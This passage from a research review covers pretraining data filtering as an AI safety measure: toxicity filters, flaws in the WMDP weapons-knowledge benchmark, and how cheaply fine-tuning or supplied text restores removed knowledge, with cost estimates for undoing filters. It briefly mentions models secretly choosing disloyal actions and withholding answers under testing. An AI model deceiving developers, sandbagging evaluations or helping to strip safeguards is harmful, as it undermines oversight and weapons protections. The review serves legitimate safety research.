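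They trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Labellers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words for those groups are disproportionately common in toxic comments. A data filter built on these labels will remove harmless text by and about these groups.

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse, which matters if a website wants to use it for moderation. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least abuse but were the worst at identifying it. Those trained on text with the *least* toxic documents removed, called an inverse filter, were the best at identifying it.

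The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of the data, also lowered question-answering performance by an average of 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that this may just reflect having less training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also removed 8% of the data and performance rose by 1.7%.

Their results for "quality" filters, which keep text resembling books and Wikipedia, show that guessing a filter's effects is risky. These filters improved most other abilities but made the models more likely to write toxic text. The classifier rated books as high in quality, but they also contained an unusual amount of profanity and sexual content.

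### How later training can reverse the result

These filtering studies all measured toxicity before post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advantage of clean data survives later detoxification. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, and each version was trained twice with different random seeds.

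The table compares models trained on clean data with models trained on 10% 4chan data. The scores are for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
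| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan model is much more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. A developer who chose between the two datasets by testing the untreated models would therefore pick the clean one and end up with a more toxic model after treatment.

The proposed explanation concerns how models represent concepts. Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity while it writes. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a push against one concept also disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

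entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger model, they could read toxicity from the internal activity more accurately when the training data included 4chan text. If this explanation is right, removing nearly all toxic text leaves the model with an entangled concept of toxicity that is hard to suppress without side effects.

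Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10% 4chan data and rose again beyond that, so the results don't support adding as much abusive text as possible. The strongest steering also made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The right amount of 4chan data for a much larger model could be quite different, and could be zero.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem using a different measure, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and taught them to refuse such requests. All of the models then complied with almost none. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and tested them again.

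A model trained on raw web data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one trained only on documents with the safest rating complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe documents, which explain the subject and its dangers, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding example refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts that explain why the requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. The full method also tags harmful passages during training and steers the model away from the tag when it generates text, which lowered the rate to 8.4%.

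Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is fairly small, and a model trained on a narrower set of documents may differ in other ways. But the large improvements all came from adding or labelling text, so a developer who only deletes documents should not expect them.

### Why weapons filters may work better

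These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering out biology text kept models ignorant through extensive hostile fine-tuning. To investigate, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the Safety Pretraining models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. They fine-tuned each for 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, and separately tried attacks that need no retraining. They then tested the models on 250 other harmful requests.

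The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average and substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which work through the prompt alone. The two models did about equally well on general ability tests, so a difference in general ability probably doesn't explain these results. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, did protect both models.

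O'Brien and colleagues think this supports their distinction between knowledge, which filtering can remove, and tendencies, which filtering changes less easily. On this view, the idea that models must see bad data to become good applies to tendencies and isn't an argument against filtering out weapons knowledge.

The distinction is plausible and fits the results so far, but the evidence for it is limited. The tests covered only one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that large models would behave the same way. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* also involves different filters, subjects and measures of success. A better test would apply both kinds of filter to otherwise identical models and attack them all the same way.

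### Changes in the classifier

Toxicity scores from different studies are also hard to compare because Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues resubmitted the RealToxicityPrompts sentences to Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 in the original 2020 ratings to 11,676, although the text was the same.

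This affected published comparisons of models. Stanford researchers who run HELM, a public benchmark, had rated the output of 37 models as they added each one, so the scores could come from different versions of Perspective. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rated all the saved output again. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

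The changes can be as large as the effects that researchers are trying to measure. For one recently published detoxification method, the expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same saved text was rescored. That drop is about two-thirds of what the strictest filter achieved in the DeepMind study, where the figure for non-toxic prompts fell from 47% to 33%. A researcher who compared a new filter with an old published baseline could have reported a large improvement even if the filter had no effect.

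Researchers can avoid this problem by rating the output of matched models at the same time, with the same version of the classifier. Comparisons within each filtering study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between studies. Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish their models' output so that others can rate it again.

Nobody will be able to do that with Perspective after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service will close then and that Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Researchers could prevent silent updates by switching to a classifier that they can download and keep unchanged. But its scores would not be comparable with Perspective's, so they would need to rescore earlier outputs before comparing them with a new model's.

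### From abusive text to catastrophic harm

Even a perfect toxicity classifier would miss most of what makes a model dangerous in an attacker's hands, because useful technical help is usually polite. An answer that brought someone closer to a biological weapon might read like a textbook and would probably score close to zero for toxicity.

A toxicity filter is also likely to leave technical knowledge in the training data. Longpre and colleagues removed categories of text from a training set, one at a time. Removing books, about 7% of the data, reduced a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%, while removing academic papers, about 13% of the data, reduced it by only 1.2%. The text that leads models to produce toxic output seems to be mostly different from the text that teaches them science.

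The connection between toxicity scores and power-seeking is no stronger. Politeness could help an AI system deceive its developers. Tice and colleagues added stories about AI behaviour to training data, and they had to measure the effect with questions about what an AI would do, because a model can select a secretly disloyal action without writing anything rude.

Toxicity might still be indirectly linked to catastrophic risk if the same tendency makes a model both abusive and willing to help with harmful requests. The experiments with 4chan data offer a limited test. Li and colleagues used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers to 200 requests. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model, even though the 4chan model was far more toxic.

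Strong steering against toxicity, however, cut the attack's success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This suggests that the two behaviours share something inside the model. But steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, so part of the drop may be general damage. With only 200 requests, the gap between 46% and 38.5% is small enough to be chance. Even if the link is real, it concerns only the models' willingness to help, not how good the help would be.

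The best argument for toxicity scores is that they measure a harm people experience. Someone who types an innocent sentence into a writing tool should not get a slur back, and human raters confirmed that filtering makes this less likely. The studies also show that changing the training data changes a model's behaviour in a predictable direction, at least before post-training. That is a good reason to try data interventions against more serious dangers. But developers who try this need to test for those dangers too, because a model could become polite and still be just as useful to someone building a weapon.

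## Multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge

Developers can test a model's weapons knowledge by asking it technical questions and counting the right answers. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues in *Deep Ignorance* both judged their training-data filters mainly by one such test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). How much their results show about danger depends on what a WMDP score measures.

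### Questions one step away from danger

A group of academics and technical consultants wrote the test (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Many of the writers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, or at the data company Scale AI. WMDP has 3,668 questions: 1,987 about computer security, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

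The team wanted any researcher to be able to use the test, but a public list of questions and answers about making weapons would help attackers. The questions therefore cover knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous kind. A precursor is something a person would have to learn first, a neighbour is a less sensitive fact from the same field, and a component is one of several parts that a weapon needs. The team dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the test against US export rules.

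This makes WMDP a proxy twice over. Neighbouring knowledge stands in for dangerous knowledge, and knowledge stands in for the ability to do harm.

The benchmark's developers tested whether its public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Both times, the model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. This is useful evidence that unlearning removes the milder and more sensitive facts together. But the same project produced both sets in the same format, and the test covered only one small model and one unlearning method.

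Asking more questions cannot show whether a model is able to use what it knows. Li, Pan and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning needed to put the facts together in the right order. They are more confident about low scores, because they think a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help.

### Anthropic's drop of 2.9 points

With four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, or 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered model scored 30.8%, or 5.8 points above chance. Since 5.8 is two-thirds of 8.7, Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction. On a test of 1,000 questions, the same scores would mean 308 right answers instead of 337.

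A correction for guessing gives a third way to describe it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this formula, the unfiltered model could answer about 11.6% of the questions without guessing and the filtered model about 7.7%, so filtering lowered the share by roughly four percentage points.

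The result is hard to apply to commercial models because the unfiltered model had very little knowledge of the subject. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, it scored 72.4% on the biology questions, which corresponds to answering about 63% of them without guessing. A filter that removes a third of a weak model's knowledge might remove less from a stronger one, which may learn the same facts from fragments that the filter missed.

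Chen and colleagues report both scores with a margin of ±0.4 points but don't say what the margin measures. If it is a standard error, the 95% range for the relative reduction runs from about 22% to 44%, so the filter had a real effect but its size is uncertain. Even this range may be too narrow. If a model answered all 3,668 questions, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the ±0.4 probably describes something else, such as variation between repeated runs. Because both models answered the same questions, some of the extra uncertainty cancels when their scores are compared, but the published scores aren't enough to calculate how much.

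Selection may also have made the result look better than it is. The researchers compared three filters on WMDP, chose the best, and reported the 33% for one of several thresholds. The best filter in a noisy comparison tends to do slightly worse when retested on new questions.

The comparison was well designed. The researchers topped up the filtered dataset so both models trained on the same number of examples. At the chosen threshold, they found no significant drop in the filtered model's performance on prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the maths results were noisier. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the lower weapons score.

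However, the classifiers' accuracy on labelled documents was a poor predictor of which filter would work. The large classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.96, and the smaller one had 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful text a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Yet filtering with both classifiers slightly raised the weapons score compared with no filtering, though this may be noise.

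### Right answers without the question

The correction for guessing assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. This assumption fails for WMDP's biology questions, because the right answer is often the longest. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. By the formula above, a model that used this rule and knew no biology would appear to know 28% of the answers.

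Three language models did even better when the researchers showed them the four options without the question, scoring 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Memorised answers probably don't explain this, since the top-scoring model's reported training data ended before WMDP came out. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three random guessers would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset.

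They then used both sets of questions to compare their own models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter removed every document flagged by the list of 6,178 keywords, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter was the same during pretraining. In midtraining, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents, so the researchers removed only 4.96% of all midtraining documents and replaced them with documents that the classifier had cleared.

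| Biology questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that models answered blind | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 in the robust subset | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| The 1,076 in the cloze subset | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, about the same as the three other, much larger models had scored without the questions. That score alone therefore does not show how much biology the unfiltered model had learned.

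On the robust subset, the filters lowered the score by about nine points. With 868 questions, and treating the results as independent samples, chance could produce a gap of up to about 4.6 points between two equally good models, so chance doesn't explain the drop. It could easily explain the difference between the two filters.

The filters also caused a large drop on the 405 questions that models had answered blind, which is odd if those questions measure only test-taking tricks. Some of the blind guesses probably relied on real knowledge, since a model that knows biology can sometimes recognise the one option that is a true statement. The robust subset may leave out some questions that test real knowledge. It may also keep some that can be answered with tricks, because it excludes only questions that all three models got right blind.

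The filtered models may have scored lower because they had seen fewer biology quizzes and were less used to the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice examples, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them barely changed. This is good evidence that the filtered model knew less about the subject.

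Filtering also had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, compared with 43.2% for the strong filter and 44.8% for the weak one. However, the check on harmless biology covered only high-school and college questions. The researchers left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP, so the check can't show how much knowledge the models lost that a vaccine researcher would want. Li, Pan and colleagues did examine this for unlearning and found that their method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

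### The same models in another format

A cloze test scores each answer on its own, so a model can't compare the options. Long answers would lose automatically if the tester multiplied the probabilities of all their tokens, so the score is an average over the n tokens:

score of an answer = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

For example, suppose a model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 20%, and each token of a four-token answer a probability of 40%. The short answer is more likely as a whole (4% against about 2.6%), but the long one counts as the model's choice because its average probability per token is higher. Random guessing would still score 25% on average. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, which left 1,076.

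The apparent size of the effect depends on the question format. The strong filter removed just under half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the robust multiple-choice questions and all of it on the cloze questions. The two subsets contain different questions, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

It is unclear whether the cloze score or the multiple-choice score better measures what a model knows. A model that knows a fact can still do badly on a cloze test because it would word the answer differently. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on all the questions but only 46.3% on the cloze subset, so a cloze score near chance is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Multiple choice can overstate knowledge, because a model that knows some general biology can rule out two options and guess between the others. An attacker would ask open questions and read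 the replies, which no WMDP format tests.

The question format can also change which of two safeguards looks better. O'Brien and colleagues tested both filtering and circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard. Models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered models on the robust multiple-choice questions, and so looked safer, but the filtered models scored lower on the cloze questions.

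Ordinary comparisons between models have the same weakness. Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, beat the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model 52.4% to 43.2% on the robust subset, but the two were level on the cloze subset.

The researchers also attacked the models through prompts, without retraining them. One attack put 16 answered questions before the real one, and another used an automatically optimised prompt. The filtered models resisted both attacks better than the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking did better than filtering against the first attack but, on average, worse against the second. Combining the two safeguards fixed the weakness to answered examples, which is a good reason to treat them as complementary.

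### False documents that raised the score

In *Deep Ignorance*, training the filtered models on documents containing false biology often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues had expected these documents to lower the scores further than removing true documents had.

In theory, a model can't learn correct facts from text that gets them wrong. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which made them better at picking the option that sounded right. They conclude that simple tests like theirs can confound this kind of experiment.

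Another possibility is that the rewriting was incomplete. For the subtle version, the researchers told a language model to leave common knowledge alone and corrupt only material at college level or above. The documents therefore still contained plenty of true biology, and a model that had seen little biology could have learned some from them.

If the first explanation is right and a model can gain points by becoming familiar with the language of virology, it can also lose points when a filter makes that language rare. Part of the drop from 43% to 34% could then reflect less familiarity with the language rather than missing facts. A test in which models wrote their own answers and experts marked them would help separate the two.

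### When a filter and its test share a source

A further problem with both studies is that the filter and the test are related. The WMDP project collected 24,453 biology papers as material for unlearning, including the papers from which its writers had drawn test questions. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from this collection and trained their classifier on it, then measured success with the WMDP questions. Because the filter was built partly from the sources of those questions, lower scores may overstate how much knowledge the model lost.

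The overlap in Anthropic's study was smaller. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer WMDP questions and used the answers as examples of harmful text. The questions helped them rank the classifiers and later judge the filtered models. The overlap didn't guarantee success here, as the combined filter's results showed.

The shared source weakens the claim that a filter removes dangerous biology in general. A filter built from these papers should work best on the facts in them, but an attacker may need other facts, perhaps from a branch of biology that WMDP omits because it was too sensitive to publish. The WMDP score therefore probably falls more than relevant knowledge as a whole.

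The filter may have done more than delete the answers. It removed 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or around 34 million, which is more than a thousand times the number of papers in the collection. The keyword list was also very broad. In a set of labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were unwanted. A filter this crude will remove a lot of biology unrelated to the questions.

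The overlap also does not undermine the basic causal result that a model trained without a subject's documents knows less about that subject. The models were matched, so the missing text is the best explanation for the missing knowledge. In separate experiments, hostile fine-tuning restored this knowledge only slowly, and the overlap does not undermine that finding either.

Researchers could fairly easily design a cleaner experiment by building the keyword list from papers on three of WMDP's six biology topics and testing the model on the other three. If the score still fell about as much on those three, the filter would generalise. If it hardly fell, developers would need to know in advance which facts an attacker will want. Researchers could also use questions written by people who had never seen the WMDP collection. The second test in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't meet this condition, because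 a language model wrote its 1,000 questions from abstracts in the same collection.

### Questions from laboratory practice

WMDP's questions also have little to do with the work that makes biology difficult. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared the questions to a science quiz. They thought this might be because WMDP's creators designed the test for research on unlearning and did not try to measure laboratory skill.

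They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. The nonprofit SecureBio, some of whose staff had also worked on WMDP, built it from problems that virologists had run into in their own experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test was meant to measure tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up from colleagues and rarely write down.

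SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how its test questions were written and selected. Sixty-eight experts, with an average of almost six years of research experience, submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

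Virologists who took the test got 22.1% right, even though SecureBio gave them questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, got 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they were given.

The low human score makes these numbers hard to interpret. The virologists grow and study viruses for a living, and they still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, so getting these questions right can't be necessary for practical success. SecureBio suggests that the answer key reflects the consensus of several experts, which one specialist often fails to guess but a model trained on the whole field guesses quite well. On that view, the test measures access to collective advice, which would be very useful to a beginner who is stuck but isn't the same as being a better virologist.

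SecureBio also says that the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't measure hazardousness as such. It covers methods that laboratories use every day, and its makers left out some material they judged too dangerous. The test is therefore also a proxy, though it is closer than WMDP to the help an attacker would want.

Ho and Berg similarly argue that a low score on tests like these is a good sign, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. They note that sceptics about AI and bioweapons stress two obstacles that text-based questions don't cover: manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think some sceptics overstate the first. Still, these obstacles are a reason to run trials with people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran one, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, because high benchmark scores had left it unclear whether models help novices.

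A harder test would not necessarily have been better for the filtering studies. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could not process images, and they scored only 43% on WMDP's robust questions before filtering. They would probably have scored close to chance on the Virology Capabilities Test even without the filter, so filtering could not have lowered their scores much. The test would be much more useful for judging a filter on a large commercial model.

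### Which questions still separate models

WMDP is too easy for the strongest models. Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that leading models scored close to the maximum on it and on most other public biology tests, with the Virology Capabilities Test as the exception. When every strong model gets a question right, we can't use that question to tell which model is more dangerous or whether a filter has made a difference.

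Item response theory, a method from educational testing, provides a way to measure this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which applies it to more than 5,000 questions and 192 models, explains that it estimates the ability of each test taker together with the difficulty and informativeness of each question. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

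The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

In an invented example, a is 1 and a filter lowers a model's ability from 4 to 3. The model's chance of answering correctly falls from 98% to 95% on an easy question with a difficulty of 0, and from 62% to 38% on a hard question with a difficulty of 3.5. The same loss of ability would therefore lower the score by 3 percentage points on a test made up of these easy questions and by 24 on a test made up of the hard ones.

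The policy institute RAND used this method on biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It found that many tasks no longer provide information about the leading models, but a "discriminating frontier" of harder tasks still does. Recent models have made most of their gains on these harder tasks, which experts also think matter most for real-world risk, although that connection is theoretical.

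An average over a whole benchmark can hide important changes on the hard questions. If 80% of a test's questions are easy and a new model improves only on the rest, by 20 points, its total rises by only four points. Similarly, a filter could look more effective than it is if it removed textbook facts but left the model's performance on hard, practical questions intact. Developers could avoid this by reporting results for the hard questions separately.

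The method's ability estimates can be misleading for filtered models. The formula gives each model a single ability, which works well when models that answer hard questions also answer easy ones. A filter can break this pattern by removing simple facts from a model that still reasons well, so that it fails easy questions and passes hard ones. But the questions on which a filtered model does worse than its estimated ability predicts could show what the filter removed.

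### What a cheap test is good for

Developers still use multiple-choice tests despite these faults, partly because anyone can repeat them. Ho and Berg looked at how eight AI companies tested for biological risk and found that the companies often described other evaluations in so little detail that outsiders had to take the results on trust. Benchmarks were the only evaluations that people could easily compare across companies and over time. Public questions also let critics find a test's flaws, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they discovered the 46% shortcut.

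Because multiple-choice tests are inexpensive, researchers can also run experiments that would otherwise never happen. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with all four combinations of their two filtering methods across pretraining and midtraining, and tested each model in two formats. No one would run a months-long laboratory trial for every combination, and it would make little sense to run one for a filter that doesn't even lower a multiple-choice score. Anthropic's combined filter didn't lower the WMDP score, although its classifier had the best result on labelled documents. A developer who had tested the classifier only on those documents might have used it on a commercial model.

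The most important use of these tests is to help rule out an ability. A model that can't answer basic questions about a subject will probably be a poor guide for anyone who relies on its memory. But a low score is convincing only if testers have tried hard to get the right answers out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. A model will also score low if it refuses to answer, handles the format badly or has learned to withhold correct answers. Good elicitation uses several formats, worked examples and repeated attempts, with the safeguards against answering switched off.

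Researchers can also test whether a model still has knowledge that its answers don't show. After unlearning, Li, Pan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed than a low score alone, though a better method might have found more.

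Even a convincing failure on these tests is weaker evidence of safety for a filtered model than for one that is weak at everything, because a user may be able to give the filtered model a paper that contains the missing facts. If the testers tried hard enough to draw out the answers, a low score can support the claim that the filtered model does not remember the material. To claim that it can't help a user build a weapon, a developer would also have to test it with the material supplied.

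## Whether removed knowledge can be restored or looked up

WMDP and similar closed-book tests measure what a model, as released, can answer from memory. Someone who wants help with a weapon can fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing subject, give a model the missing text, or let it search for that text. Closed-book scores therefore apply only to users who do none of these things.

### Retraining the filtered models

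O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands a hostile user by fine-tuning their own *Deep Ignorance* models on the WMDP project's collection of biology papers. They went through the collection twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the model from a batch of text) and 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because WMDP's questions draw on the same papers.

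The filtered models resisted the attack throughout. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail much sooner, within several hundred steps and sometimes within a few dozen, probably because they hide knowledge instead of removing it. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

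One other attack, which directly manipulated the filtered models' internal activity, did better. It raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not raise cloze scores. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also caution that tests like theirs cover only the attacks tried, and that a different attack might work better.

### Supplying the missing text

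The researchers also used their second test, the 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version included only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one on the open-book version.

Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. Models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when the answer was in the text they had just read. Combining it with filtering covered both weaknesses, but only against an attacker who used one method at a time:

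| Safeguard | Fine-tuning on biology papers | Source text supplied | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Held | Held | Failed |

For the open-book test, the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract in hand, so the result mainly shows that a filtered model can still understand text it is given. It doesn't show that the model could find the right paper among thousands or combine the results of ten papers into a workable plan.

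### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps take little computing. In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. They worked from the reported running time of about 17 hours on two high-end chips for four attacks. At that rate, one full attack would take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

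A rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this attack needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at a third of its top speed would take around ten hours. The model's original training took about 15,600 chip-hours.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and Maiwald and colleagues add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. It also assumes that the full run restores the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant at that point. If recovery was incomplete, the true cost is higher, though even ten times the computing would cost only about $500.

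O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand, so they see good data as a more serious obstacle than the cost of computing. Since the WMDP datasets and questions together cost over $200,000 to make, they suggest that a useful collection might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. They acknowledge that this is a guess, because nobody has measured how data quality affects the attack. A cheaper, messier collection might work nearly as well.

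The computing, data and expertise needed to restore a filtered model's lost ability are easier to interpret than a drop in accuracy. It is hard to tell how much a fall from 43% to 34% on a biology test would hinder an attacker, but fairly clear how much they would be hindered by needing $50 of computing and a good collection of papers. We can compare those requirements with the resources of a lone amateur or an organised group, and with what it would take to use a different model.

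Suppose one filter lowers a benchmark score by ten points and costs $50 to undo, while another lowers it by four points and costs $50,000 to undo. The first looks better on the benchmark, but only the second would do any lasting good against someone with $1,000 and some technical skill.

If a model's weights are open, the removed knowledge may only have to be restored once, because the first person to do it can upload the restored model for everyone else. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Making restoration difficult enough to deter most people may therefore give little protection if one capable person is willing to do it and share the result.

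### The protein-model study

Maiwald and colleagues' main experiment directly measured how much effort it takes to restore removed knowledge in protein language models, which learn from proteins instead of human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn by filling in hidden ones. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are small and usually open-weight, and they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have therefore excluded large sets of viral data from training.

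The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. For each size, they compared a model trained on the full protein database with models trained on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, 0.11% of the database. The widest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, 4.8% of the database.

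Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins at every size and barely affected other proteins. The results for two more practical tasks depended on size:

- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutated proteins and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. For viral proteins, filtering lowered it by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. There was no clear effect in smaller models.
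- **Predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch.** With all viral proteins removed, precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

The effect varied widely across virus families, which the averages don't show. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the 3-billion-parameter model's decline in filling in viral proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. By the researchers' figures, six of the 31 viral mutation datasets, all from this family, accounted for more than half of the total decline in those predictions. Two other families, with five and nine datasets, showed almost no change.

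The unfiltered models performed best on Retroviridae, so filtering could lower performance most there. A developer who reported only the average for viral proteins could make the protection seem broad, when most of the effect was in that one family.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. The table shows how much computing the models trained with the widest filter needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The researchers tested the models only at intervals, so most results are ranges. The dollar figures use their assumptions of $4 per chip-hour and chips running at 34% of top speed.

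| Model size (parameters) | Filling in viral proteins | Predicting viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

Recovery was nearly complete. On individual mutation datasets, the restored models ended within 0.136 of the unfiltered ones, and they lost little performance on non-viral proteins. The estimates exclude the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. Further training on data the filter had not excluded also recovered part of the lost performance.

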